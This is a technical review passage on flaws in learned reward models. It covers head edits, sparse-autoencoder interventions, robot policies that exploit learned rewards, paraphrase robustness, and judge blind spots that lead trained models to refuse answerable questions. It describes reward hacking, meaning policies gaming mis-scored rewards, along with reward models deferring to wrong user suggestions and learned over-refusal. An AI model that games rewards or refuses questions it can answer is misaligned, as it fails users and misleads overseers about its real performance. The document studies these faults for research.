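If a reward model already encodes a flaw in an answer, changing only the model's head should be enough to make it penalize that flaw. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eight open reward models. Its benchmark pairs a sound answer with a flawed one of similar length. For the legal and policy questions, lawyers wrote or revised the sound answers, and a language model introduced one flaw into each, for example by removing a necessary caveat. When the flaw was a missing caveat, one reward model preferred the sound answer in only 21% of pairs.

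For the types of flaw that a model handled worst, the team collected training pairs in which it preferred the flawed answer. They averaged the displacement in h from sound to flawed answers to get one direction for each type of flaw. The edited head is

new w = w − α × (the part of w that lies along these directions)

When α = 1, the edited head is at right angles to the directions, so the model still encodes the attribute but no longer scores it. When α is above 1, the sign reverses and the model penalizes what it used to reward. Liu and colleagues chose α for each model by testing it on other pairs. The eight chosen values ranged from 1.10 to 2.50, so the best setting always penalized the flaws rather than ignoring them.

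On new pairs with the targeted flaws, the rate at which the models preferred the sound answer rose by more than 20 percentage points on average. For FsfairX, it rose from 57.5% to 87.0%. Since the edit leaves h unchanged, h must already have contained information that separated most flawed answers from sound ones. Some of this information may be the writing style of the language model that introduced the flaws, because it wrote the flawed answers in both the training and test pairs. But accuracy on a separate benchmark also rose for seven of the eight models.

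FsfairX gave weight to the flaw, but the weighting was wrong or inconsistent. The cosine between its head and the displacement towards flawed answers was 0.00 over all the training pairs, which at first suggested an unused attribute, but 0.11 over the pairs in which it scored the flawed answer higher. The second value had to be positive, because those pairs were selected by the head's own scores. Even so, it means that the flaw raised the score in some pairs and lowered it in others, and that these effects cancelled out in the average. *BiasReducer* (2026) also edits the head to reduce its dependence on chosen attributes, and limits how much the edit may reduce accuracy.

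### Removing formatting inside the network

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, intervened in earlier layers to stop reward models from favoring well-formatted answers. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They compared 500 answers with and without formatting, found ten features that responded to formatting, and set these to zero while the reward model ran.

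One study tested six reward models on pairs of correct and incorrect answers. The correct answer had richer formatting than the incorrect one in the easy pairs, the same formatting in the normal pairs, and plainer formatting in the hard pairs.

| Pairs | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88.1% | 83.0% |
| Normal | 74.2% | 73.1% |
| Hard | 46.2% | 53.5% |

Before the intervention, the models were right on 74% of the normal pairs, so correctness already affected their scores. But they gave it too little weight relative to formatting, which often outweighed it in the hard pairs. About 70% of the difference between easy and hard pairs remained after the intervention.

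A simpler intervention shows why earlier layers must be tested separately. Subtracting one fixed vector, the average difference between formatted and plain answers, from the last layer's activity would change every score by the same amount and leave every comparison unchanged. Subtracting it from the activity in earlier layers lowered Skywork's accuracy on easy pairs from 88.9% to 20.8% and raised it on hard pairs from 47.3% to 81.5%.

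Sun and colleagues also applied the ten features from Skywork to five other reward models built on the same language model. Accuracy on hard pairs rose in all five, but accuracy on normal pairs fell by 1.1 points in one model and 10.4 in another. The researchers conclude that the models encode formatting in similar ways but differ in how they use it in scoring.

Sparse features can also make a reward head easier to inspect. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of such features, and had GPT-4o describe what each one responds to. One feature, for ethical considerations such as privacy, is active in answers that people tend to prefer. If a feature for a valued attribute had a weight close to zero, and no other feature carried the same information into the score, the model would encode the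 attribute without scoring it. GPT-4o's descriptions could be wrong, so an investigator would still have to change the attribute in real answers and check whether the score changes.

### Training a policy against an unused attribute

To demonstrate harm completely, researchers would need to find an attribute that people value and that a reward model encodes but doesn't score, train a policy on that reward model, and observe the attribute getting worse. None of the studies above does all of this. Liu and colleagues state that they did not test their edited reward models in training, and Sun and colleagues' main experiments measure only how reward models rank existing answers.

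*reward-lens* proposes a related experiment. Researchers would leave one aspect of quality out of the evaluation when training a reward model, use the library to predict which aspect a policy will neglect, then train a policy and check the prediction. The author had not run this experiment, and it is unclear whether anyone has since. To show that a reward model encodes an attribute without scoring it, the experiment would also need a probe and an intervention, because a model trained without an attribute might not encode it at all.

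Editing the head would allow a more controlled test. Researchers could use the *HARVE* formula with α = 1 to remove a valued attribute, such as dose accuracy, from the head without changing the rest of the network. They could then train one policy with the original head and another with the edited one. If doses became less accurate only with the edited head, the missing weight would be the likely cause.

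They would also have to recheck the score response on the trained policy's answers. In the two-number example, a wrong dose moved h by (1, −2) and left the score unchanged. If it moved h by (1, −1) in the unusual answers the policy learned to write, it would raise the score by 1. Training would then favor wrong doses even if they brought no other advantage.

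## Robots whose reward network saw everything and still scored the wrong thing

Adding information about the food to the feeding network's inputs removed one cause of failure, but not all of them. In their main experiments, Tien and colleagues gave reward networks every input that the true reward depends on and still got policies that failed. The three simulated tasks were moving the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target, feeding a person, and scratching an itch on a person's arm.

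The method was the same as in the hidden-food experiment. The table below compares policies trained on the learned reward with policies trained on the true one. The results are for the study's largest dataset, which has 52,326 comparisons.

| Task | Test pairs ranked correctly | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward | Learned score of the two policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 0.100 | 0.827 | 45.0 and 3.4 |
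| Feeding | 97.6% | 0.603 | 0.990 | 277.2 and 124.0 |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 0.013 | 0.970 | 16.6 and 10.3 |

The last column rules out weak policy training as the explanation. In all three tasks, the reward network gave the worse policy the higher score, so training did find a policy with a high learned reward. In a simulated running task with the largest dataset, by contrast, the network scored the good policy at 816 and the newly trained one at 191, so the policy's training was at fault. The true reward in that task depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was a single input.

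With more comparisons, success at feeding rose from 0.057 (780 pairs) to 0.603 (52,326 pairs), but success at scratching rose only from 0 to 0.013. The feeding result is the least certain of the three because the study also gives a figure of 0.973.

### A spoon behind the head

The network received the spoon's position minus the mouth's in each of three directions. Let d be the front-to-back difference, negative when the spoon is in front of the face and positive when it is behind. The position score should be highest at d = 0 and fall on both sides, as −|d| does, but the learned score kept rising with d, even past the mouth.

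| Position of the spoon | d (cm) | Correct score, −\|d\| | Signed score, d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm in front of the mouth | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| 10 cm in front | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 cm behind | 10 | −10 | 10 |
| 30 cm behind | 30 | −30 | 30 |

The two scores are equal in front of the face, so they rank every pair of motions there identically and give the same training loss. Successful runs all approach from the front, so the data gave the network little or no training signal about what happens behind the head. A larger dataset may contain a few runs that go there, which could be why more data helped.

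The network was large enough to learn the correct score. Two hidden units can compute |d|, one responding to positive values of d and the other to negative values, and the first layer had 128 units.

Because the position score adds up over time, an error in it can outweigh a correct score for the food. Suppose the network gives 500 points for getting food into the mouth, plus one point per step for each centimeter the spoon is behind the mouth. A robot that feeds the person and then holds the spoon at the mouth for 100 steps earns 500 points. A robot that skips the feeding and holds the spoon 10 cm behind the mouth for 100 steps earns 1,000.

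The signed score uses closeness to the mouth inconsistently. Moving the spoon a centimeter closer raises the score by 1 when the spoon is in front of the mouth and lowers it by 1 when the spoon is behind it. The swap argument doesn't describe this failure, because behind the head the robot can raise the score just by moving the spoon away from the mouth, without giving up an unscored attribute to gain a scored one.

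### A scratch the network did not compute

In the scratching task, the true reward counts a scratch only when the tool touches the arm close to the itch, the contact point has moved by more than a minimum distance, and the force stays under a limit, which Erickson and colleagues give as 10 newtons. The network's input included the tool's current and previous positions, its position relative to the itch, and its current and previous force. Together these were enough to work out whether the robot had scratched.

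The network learned a simpler score that gave fairly constant positive weights to the movements of the last two joints and to two components of the tool's position relative to the itch. The resulting policy kept the tool near the itch while turning the last section of the arm in circles.

A score that adds up the conditions can rank single steps correctly and still rank whole runs wrongly. Suppose it gives one point for each condition that holds. A proper scratch earns 3 points and anything else earns at most 2. Over 200 steps, a robot that always rubs the itch too hard earns 400 points. A robot that spends 100 steps approaching, with no condition met, and 100 steps scratching properly earns only 300.

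Tien and colleagues then gave the network a ready-made input, "scratched", which indicates whether all the conditions hold, and performance rose sharply. The estimated Kullback-Leibler divergence between the policy's behavior and the reward model's training data was 8.6 with this input and 15.6 without it. The input added no information about the run, but the network no longer had to combine the conditions itself. The team suspects that training favors correlations between a few variables that last throughout a run, rather than a relation between many variables that each matter only in certain contexts.

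The other inputs determined "scratched", so the information was already in the input. The network could have represented the attribute without using it, and nobody trained a probe to check. But the labels depended on scratching, so if the last hidden layer had carried a clear "scratched" signal, training should have given that signal weight, and adding a second copy should have changed little. The large improvement therefore suggests that the network never learned to represent the attribute.

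Inconsistent use also describes the failure poorly, because the responses to movement and position stayed about the same when they should have changed with the context. The scratching failure best fits the possibility outside the three cases, where the input contains the attribute but the network does not compute it.

### How optimization left the training data

The training trajectories differed mainly in how often random actions replaced the expert's. Many things change as a robot acts more randomly, so a network can rank most of these trajectories correctly without measuring what made some better than others. The test trajectories came from the same process and had the same correlations.

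In the reaching task, the network correctly scored a folded arm below an arm that reached the target, but it scored a folded arm that was spinning fast above both. It had learned a slight positive weight on angular velocity, which does not affect the true reward.

A variable with a small weight can dominate the score if the policy can make the variable large. Suppose the score per step is 0.01 times the rotation speed minus the distance to the target, and the distance never exceeds 0.4. At training speeds of up to 5, rotation adds at most 0.05, so distance decides most comparisons. At a speed of 100, rotation adds 1, which is more than the robot can lose by missing the target.

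Removing the irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles and angular velocities, greatly improved reaching. It didn't fix feeding, because the signed distance is a relevant input. Developers who remove inputs also risk leaving out something that matters, as the missing food mattered.

In an earlier version of the study, linear reward models gave a large weight to force. In successful runs the robot had touched the person, while in most failures it had dropped the food or swung its arm without touching anyone. One policy learned to press the spoon against the person's head, and another pressed the scratching tool against the robot's own base.

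The final study also measured the EPIC distance from the learned rewards to the true reward, both on the training data and on the behavior that policies learned. In one comparison, a larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the training data (0.210 against 0.233) but farther from it on the policies' behavior (0.707 against 0.598), where its score was essentially uncorrelated with the true reward. Choosing between the two networks by their distance on the training data would have selected the worse one.

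Two obvious remedies failed. Penalizing behavior that a separate network judged to be unlike the training data made performance worse, apparently because the policy learned to exploit that network too. The team also collected new comparisons during training. In each of 50 rounds, they added 10 trajectories from the latest policy, labeled them and updated both networks. Test error stayed very low, but the policy still performed poorly.

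The second result is surprising, because labeled runs behind the head should directly contradict the signed distance. The updates may have been too small, or each new policy may have found a different fault. However, *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) found that labeling a planning robot's own trajectories helped more than any other fix tested.

### Low error and high regret

A theoretical result explains why test accuracy gave so little warning. Fluri and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, compare a reward model's expected error on its data distribution with regret, the true reward lost by following the trained policy instead of the best one. They prove two things:

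- A sufficiently low expected test error guarantees low regret, even in the worst case.
- For any fixed level of test error, there are realistic data distributions that still allow high regret.

These are compatible because how low the error must be depends on the data. Suppose the spoon is behind the head in 1 of every 1,000 recorded steps, and the score is wrong by 20 points there and exact everywhere else. The average error is 0.02 points per step, but a policy that stays behind the head is mis-scored by 20 points at every step. To rule out such a policy, the average error would have to be well below 0.02. If the data contains no such steps, even an average error of zero doesn't rule it out.

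Fluri and colleagues call a data distribution unsafe if it allows this mismatch, which happens when the data misses important scenarios. They also show that penalizing a policy for moving away from a reference policy, as developers do in RLHF, does not always prevent the mismatch.

Bakshi and Bose put a number on the danger for robots that plan by search. Their planner generates 256 variations on a plan from a policy that imitates demonstrations, scores each with a learned reward and favors the best. They prove that

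|predicted gain − true gain| ≤ spread of the score's errors × distance moved

The spread is the standard deviation of the errors across the candidate plans, and the distance measures how unevenly the planner weights those plans. The distance is 0 if the planner weights all plans equally, about 3.9 if it splits the weight equally among the best 16, and about 16 if it takes only the best one. With an error spread of 0.1 points, taking only the best plan could overstate the true gain by up to 1.6 points. For linear rewards, the paper also proves a bound on the number of labels needed for safe search. The bound grows in proportion to how much more the candidates vary than the labeled pairs do.

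In one test, a simulated robot had to open a drawer. One of the researchers compared 300 pairs of clips without knowing the true ranking, and agreed with it on about 98% of the pairs they could decide. The robot opened the drawer in all 20 runs with the gentlest search, but failed in all 20 when it searched harder on the same learned reward. The imitating policy, with no search, succeeded in all 10 runs.

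### Ignored or reversed where it matters

A reward model can rank nearly all test pairs correctly even though the policy trained on it ignores or reverses an attribute. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) produced both outcomes by controlling a single correlation. A simulated robot had to pick up the larger of two cubes, and in the training comparisons the larger cube was always red and the smaller one always blue.

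A network that received numerical descriptions of the scene ranked 98.0% of ordinary test pairs correctly, but only 54.0%, close to chance, after the team swapped the colors. A network that received camera images fell from 83.3% to 16.7%, because it now usually gave the higher score to the run in which the robot picked up the smaller cube, the reverse of the size preference in the labels.

Both attributes explained the training labels perfectly, so the comparisons could not determine which one the network should use. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) describes a similar test in which an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. If the recorded agents stop only at the goal, still water predicts success. The researchers trained each method five times, and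 average performance depended mainly on how many runs learned the wrong goal.

To fix this, Hwang and colleagues gave a reason with each comparison, such as "the cube is larger", and trained the network to base its preference on that reason. When the network was trained on two tasks with opposite color patterns, its accuracy after the swap was 82.0% with reasons and 60.0% without them.

Large reward models that score robot videos have related faults. *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* (2026) describes a run in which nuts were spilling off the plate, but the robot still got high scores because it seemed to make steady progress. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained policies against such models. The robot had to open the middle drawer, and the failure they studied was opening the upper one.

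The reward model, Robometer, scored a randomly chosen successful run above a randomly chosen failed one 85.0% of the time, but only 53.9% of the time when the failure was a wrong-drawer run. The overall figure was still high because wrong-drawer runs made up only about 17% of the failures, and the figure for the rest must have been about 91%.

Training against Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the wrong-drawer rate by 10.9. Training on a correct signal from the simulator raised the success rate by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by 1.6. Luo and colleagues explain that an outcome becomes more common when it scores higher than the runs it can replace. Opening the wrong drawer scored well above the many runs that achieved little, so training increased it even though it did not score higher than success. On a physical robot, the wrong-drawer rate was 8.3% before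 training, 24.2% after training against Robometer and 10.0% after training on the correct signal.

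## Text reward models that score the same attribute differently from one input to the next

The feeding robot's score rose as the spoon neared the mouth from the front and fell as it approached from behind. A text reward model can also score the same attribute differently depending on context, but some of that variation is correct. For example, a good reward model rewards brevity when someone asks for the fire department's number, but rarely when someone asks how vaccines work.

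### When context should matter

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* divides the attributes of an answer into causal ones, which determine quality, and spurious ones, such as formatting, which only accompany quality in the training data. The true reward depends only on the question and the causal attributes, so the effect of a causal attribute may vary with the question and with other causal attributes. This suggests that a reward model uses a causal attribute inconsistently if the attribute's effect on the score also varies with spurious attributes. Which attributes are spurious can depend on the question, since a table is part of a good answer if the user asked for one.

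A spurious attribute can distort a reward model's scores even when the model uses another attribute consistently. Suppose a model adds 1.5 points for a correct dose and 2 points for a table, whatever the dose. Correcting the dose always adds 1.5 points, so the model uses the dose consistently, but the weight on tables makes it score a wrong dose in a table above a correct dose in prose. If the model instead adds 1.5 points for a correct dose in prose and nothing for one in a table, it uses the dose inconsistently, even if it gives tables no bonus. Comparing a correct dose with a wrong one in the same format distinguishes these faults, because a fixed bonus for the format cancels out.

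Sometimes an attribute's effect on the score should change sign from one answer to another. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a reward model able to judge a question should rank answers in this order: right and direct, right but hedged, wrong but hedged, wrong and direct. Hedging should then lower the score of a right answer and raise that of a wrong one. A reward model that penalizes hedging everywhere treats it consistently but ranks wrong answers in the wrong order.

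### Twenty-eight changes that should not matter

RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, consists of prompts with a better and a worse answer, and a model gets an item right if it scores the better answer higher. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, altered these items with 28 transformations that should leave the order of the two answers unchanged:

- *Nine templates* that keep the meaning by design, such as adding quotation marks, putting spaces around punctuation or appending "and true is true". Two of them encode the prompt in a simple cipher and explain the cipher.
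- *Ten imitations of everyday noise*, such as paraphrases, typos and translation into Spanish and back. These don't always keep the meaning. Converting one answer to speech and back turned "sharks" into "sharps".
- *Nine changes for particular subjects*. For example, one shortens the variable names in a Python program, which leaves its function intact, and four add prompts designed to elicit harmful answers.

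Some changes preserve only the ranking. Quotation marks around both answers make both slightly worse, which is no reason to reverse their order.

The team tested ten of the top models on RewardBench as of December 2024. Seven output a score and have 3 to 27 billion parameters. The other three are language models that pick one of two answers, with up to 70 billion parameters. The table shows the results for the Skywork-Reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B.

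| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks around the prompt and both answers | 91% | 92% |
| Paraphrase of the prompt and both answers | 91% | 75% |
| Letters replaced by look-alikes from other alphabets | 90% | 59% |
| "# bad" after each line of both programs | 93% | 93% |
| "# bad" after each line of the right program, "# good" after each line of the wrong one | 93% | 22% |
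| Formats of the right and wrong math answers swapped | 95% | 73% |

Larger models had the same problem. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 8 points in a model with 20 billion parameters and by 10 points in one with 70 billion. Of the seven models that output a score, the one with the highest original accuracy no longer ranked first under 18 of the 28 transformations.

The size of an accuracy drop doesn't show which fault caused it. Comments that labeled the right program bad and the wrong one good took Skywork's accuracy far below chance, but comments that labeled both programs bad left it unchanged. The model seems to give the comment a large weight that cancels when both programs have it, so the fault is mainly that it overweights a spurious feature. The math result has a similar explanation. In RewardBench, every right math answer has its final result in a box and every wrong one has it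 under an "Answer" heading, and the models apparently learned to favor the box.

Paraphrases and look-alike letters alter both answers, so a fixed bonus or penalty for the change would mostly cancel out. That makes these drops better evidence that the weight on quality changed with the wording. Look-alike letters have the advantage that a person sees the same text before and after. But the network receives different tokens and may be unable to recognize the altered words. The drop would then occur because quality is missing from the network's internal activity, not because the network uses it inconsistently.

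A consistent reward model shouldn't become more accurate when the same comment is added to both programs in a pair. But QRM-Llama3.1-8B ranked 70% of the program pairs correctly, and 91% once both programs carried the comment "# bad". Accuracy records only the net change, so a model that gained as many correct rankings as it lost would look stable. Wu and colleagues found that some input transformations changed the scores drastically while hardly affecting accuracy.

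### Faults in newer reward models

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models. One was an older model based on DeBERTa, an early language model, and the four newer ones included the leader on RewardBench's successor. Their clearest example of a model using an attribute inconsistently involves correctness. They selected questions on which a reward model gave the right answer the highest score, then added a suggestion from the user to the prompt without changing the answers to be scored.

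| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

The ideal figures are 0% and 100%. A user's opinion can be evidence when a reward model is uncertain, but here each model had already ranked the correct answer first without the opinion. Even a correct suggestion sometimes caused a model to rank a different answer first.

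The models varied too little in how they scored hedging. All five preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong answers, the reverse of the proposed order. When the right answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models' accuracy at choosing it fell by 22.6% on average.

The team compared wrong answers to school math problems with right answers of 171 words on average, and then with versions of the right answers that a language model had expanded to 477 words. Lengthening the right answers made the DeBERTa model choose them more often and several newer models choose them less often. The newer models' developers had probably overcorrected when they curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers. Removing a direction from the models' internal activity reduced the faults related to length and hedging, but could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions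 without other losses.

### Rewriting an answer twice

The expanded math answers may have changed in more than length. The double-rewrite method that Reber and colleagues developed aims to cancel such side effects. Let y be an answer, and let Re(y, 1) and Re(y, 0) be versions rewritten to have or to lack the attribute. The estimated effect on the score r is:

- for an answer that has the attribute: r(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(Re(y, 0))
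- for an answer that lacks it: r(Re(y, 1)) − r(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

The method averages these differences over a dataset. The original answer's score never enters the calculation.

To test the method on an attribute whose true effect they knew, the researchers chose whether a film review starts with a vowel, which shouldn't affect the score, and added typos only to reviews that started with one. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also fixed the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the initial vowel but not the typos, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite wrongly suggests that an initial vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero.

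Over the whole dataset, the estimate from double rewrites stayed close to zero no matter how many typos the researchers added. The estimate from single rewrites and the plain difference between group averages both became more negative as the typos increased.

Reber and colleagues prove that the method is right on average under two assumptions:

1. The rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. An assistant that added a safety warning only when making a dose wrong would violate this.
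2. The score is a sum of two parts. One depends on the attribute and on features that rewriting never changes, and the other depends on features that rewriting may change.

They present these assumptions as sufficient conditions and don't claim that the assumptions always hold. The second one rules out some of the inconsistency this section describes. In the earlier example, a correct dose added 1.5 points in prose and nothing in a table, or 0.75 on average. If the rewriter turns every table into prose, the method compares two prose versions of every answer, and its estimate is 1.5.

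On real reward models, the method estimated much smaller effects of length than a plain comparison of long and short answers did. The researchers conclude that the reported "length bias" may be mainly an artifact of the plain comparison. They also tested a model built to remove several biases of another reward model, FsfairX, including its preference for length. They estimate that the newer model improved less than it seemed to and may have acquired a penalty on complexity.

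This doesn't refute the later finding that several newer models penalize long answers, because the models and tasks differ. But the later experiment compared original answers with answers rewritten once, so its estimates of the penalty's size may include the effects of other changes the rewriter made.

### An average effect of zero

Double rewriting estimates an average effect, which can be zero when opposite effects cancel, however large the sample. If a correct dose raises the score by 1 on half the inputs and lowers it by 1 on the rest, a sample of 1,000 answers gives an average effect of about 0, with a standard error of 1/√1,000, or about 0.03. A researcher would report an effect of about zero with a 95% interval of roughly ±0.06, which looks like strong evidence that the model ignores doses.

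A policy trained on this reward would behave very differently from one trained on a reward that ignored doses, as the tilt formula for the ideal policy shows. As before, β is 0.5 and the starting policy gives the right dose four times as often as the doubled one, so 80% of doses are right. A score response of +1 multiplies the odds by exp(1/0.5), about 7.4, and a response of −1 divides them by the same factor.

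| Inputs | Score response | Right doses before training | Right doses after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half that reward a right dose | +1 | 80% | 97% |
| Half that penalize it | −1 | 80% | 35% |
| All inputs together | 0 on average | 80% | 66% |
| Reward model that ignores doses | 0 everywhere | 80% | 80% |

Training makes doses worse overall although the average effect is zero, and it needs no trade-off with another attribute to do so.

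Individual estimates can reveal such a pattern, but they are noisy. Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen answers to everyday questions, with the scores that ArmoRM gave to each version. The longer version scores higher in all eight comparisons between an original and its first rewrite, by 0.019 on average. When the two rewrites are compared, the longer one scores higher five times and lower three times. The average difference between them is only 0.002, although the typical difference, ignoring its sign, is 0.007. The mixed signs could mean that the effect of length varies between answers, or only that the rewrites also differ in ways other than length.

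Repeating the procedure would help separate these explanations. A researcher could estimate the effect twice for each answer, with fresh rewrites each time, then multiply the two estimates and average the products across answers. Independent noise cancels in this average, which would be about 1 for the model in the table that alternates between +1 and −1, and about 0 for a model that ignores doses.

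### Training for consistency

Wu and colleagues tried to make a reward model more consistent by training it on paraphrases. Let s be the rating an answer has in the training data, y the answer and y′ its paraphrase. They minimized

(r(y) − s)² + α × (r(y) − r(y′))²

with α set to 10. A gap of 0.5 between the scores of an answer and its paraphrase then adds as much to the loss as an error of about 1.6 in the score itself.

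| Type of item | Original items, standard training | Original items, consistency training | Altered items, standard training | Altered items, consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Code and math | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

The drop in accuracy from original to altered items shrank in every category, and by about half in chat. The benefit extended to changes absent from training, such as an instruction to ignore part of the prompt. The researchers also used both reward models to improve a chatbot's answers, either by picking the best of 64 or by training on such picks. A language-model judge rated the answers obtained with the consistency-trained reward model better in up to 59% of cases.

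The consistent model's smaller drop is partly due to its lower accuracy on the original items, and on safety it was less accurate on the altered items too. The added term rewards equal scores for paraphrases, so a model that gave every answer the same score would satisfy it. If a reward model penalizes wrong doses in some phrasings and not in others, it could become consistent by penalizing them in all phrasings or in none. The added term favors neither, so the ratings have to determine which happens. In this experiment, the ratings came from general conversations without explicit safety examples.

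*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* presents a method meant to train for both sensitivity and consistency. A language model lists the attributes that determine quality, then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one attribute at a time, and the reward model is trained to prefer the better version. To discourage reliance on spurious attributes, the method also attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as ties. The paper reports that average accuracy on RewardBench rose by up to 5.4%, and accuracy on safety by up to 13.2%. Developers don't have to know the spurious attributes in advance. However, if the language model leaves an attribute that determines quality off its list, that attribute gets no targeted pairs.

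Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, change the network instead of the data. They split its internal activity into two parts and let the reward head read only one. They train an extra network to predict people's choices from the other part, and adjust the split during training so that those predictions fail. This moves useful information into the part the head reads, but keeping length out of that part depends on a separate penalty on how much information it holds.

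In one test, the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" opened 80% of the preferred answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data, it was equally common in preferred and rejected answers. A standard reward model ranked 59.2% of dialogue pairs correctly after training on the skewed data, compared with 70.6% after training on clean data. The factored model's accuracy fell much less, from 72.3% to 70.6%.

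Yang and colleagues also report that the factored model's average score hardly varied with the length of math answers. This is weaker evidence, because long and short answers differ in other ways.

### Twelve verdicts about former capitals

What a policy learns from an inconsistent reward depends on whether it can recognize the inputs where the reward is wrong. Yue and Vance (2026) studied this in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, using 814 training runs. They trained two small language models, from the Llama and Qwen families, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". A model earned 1 point if a grader accepted its answer, 0 if the grader rejected it, and 0.5 for not answering.

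In the researchers' main example, the grader was a language-model judge that was not given the correct answers. It estimated the probability that an answer was right and accepted answers above a threshold the researchers set. At a threshold of 0.5, the judge accepted so many wrong answers that the models never learned to abstain. The researchers therefore raised the threshold until the judge accepted only about 35% of the untrained model's answers, which for Llama meant a probability above 0.98. When Llama answered that the capital of the Roman Republic was Rome, the judge gave the answer a probability of 0.96, so Llama received no reward for it.

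Seventeen of the 750 training questions asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered twelve correctly, and the judge rejected eleven of those answers. The researchers then tested Llama on 270 former states that were not in the training data. Before training, it gave the right capital for 187 of them. After training, it refused to answer 98% of those 187 questions, but only about 1% of the questions about present-day capitals that it had answered correctly. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused, so it had not lost the information.

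This reward scores correctness inconsistently. On the test questions, the judge would have accepted 86% of Llama's right answers about present-day states but 13% of those about former ones. A right answer about a former state would thus earn 0.13 points on average, less than the 0.5 for abstaining. A policy that can recognize questions about former states, but can't predict the verdict on each answer, scores highest by refusing them all. This would explain why Llama also refused 95% of the questions about former states where the judge would have accepted the capital.

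To check that the twelve training answers caused the refusals, Yue and Vance replaced the judge in training with a fixed list of a judge's rejections, changing only the verdicts on those twelve answers. In one version, the list was lenient and accepted as many answers as a grader with the answer key. Llama refused 5% of the former capitals when the list accepted all twelve answers and 90% when it rejected them all. Each figure is the average of three runs, which ranged from 0% to 13% in the first case and from 79% to 100% in the second.

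With a stricter list, they varied the number of rejections:

| Rejected, of the twelve | Former capitals Llama refused | Former capitals Qwen refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Qwen's last two figures are too close to distinguish with only two runs each. Both models refused some former capitals even with no rejections among the twelve, because a strict grader encourages abstention in general.

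The loss was hard to see in overall accuracy, partly because the category is small. Only 11 of the 750 questions in the ordinary test set concerned former capitals that Llama had gotten right. Refusing all 11 loses half a point on each, which lowers the average by 0.7 on a scale of 0 to 100. In the lenient version, the average score with the answer key fell from 74.1 to 71.4 when the list rejected the twelve answers, but runs with the same list differed by up to 3.4 points. The share of questions Llama declined to answer even fell, from 8% to 6%.

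Strict judges also shifted refusals between categories without increasing the total. Models trained with them withheld 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for models trained with equally strict but random rejections. The models trained with judges refused more in the categories where the judge accepted least, and less in several others. A developer who monitored only accuracy and the overall abstention rate would not have noticed this shift.

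Grading errors that followed no recognizable pattern had little effect on the models' answers to new questions. One artificial grader accepted a fixed 35% of wrong answers, chosen by a scrambling formula. After the models were trained with this grader, it accepted about 84% of their wrong answers on the training questions but only 35% to 36% on new ones, the rate expected by chance. The models had memorized which individual answers were rewarded. An inconsistency that looks like random noise may therefore do less lasting damage than one tied to a topic or format, even if both lower the reward model's accuracy equally.

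Combining five judges by majority vote did not solve the problem. The judges largely agreed on which right answers to reject. Set to the same strictness, the majority vote rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and the trained models refused 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the former capitals.

A second category, questions about which country a place is in, showed a similar loss. The study used short answers and language-model judges with a threshold, and did not test reward heads trained on comparisons. In one attempt at a different task about refusing requests, the judges' rejections did not cluster by category, so the effect remains untested in longer answers.

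Yue and Vance recommend counting a judge's rejections by type of question before training and the model's refusals by type afterwards. They also found a reward that largely avoided the problem without a judge. They sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained model and rewarded the most common answer if at least 20 samples gave it. Otherwise they rewarded only "I don't know". On average, models trained this way scored within 0.2 points of those trained with the answer key, and Llama refused 11% of the questions about former capitals.

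## Which kind of omission the classic argument requires

The swap argument requires only that lowering the omitted attribute leaves the score unchanged. This condition concerns the score response, so it doesn't matter whether the attribute never reaches the network or the network encodes it without scoring it. If a reward model responds to an attribute weakly, or only in some contexts, the argument needs a more general form that compares two score responses.

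### When giving up an attribute raises the score

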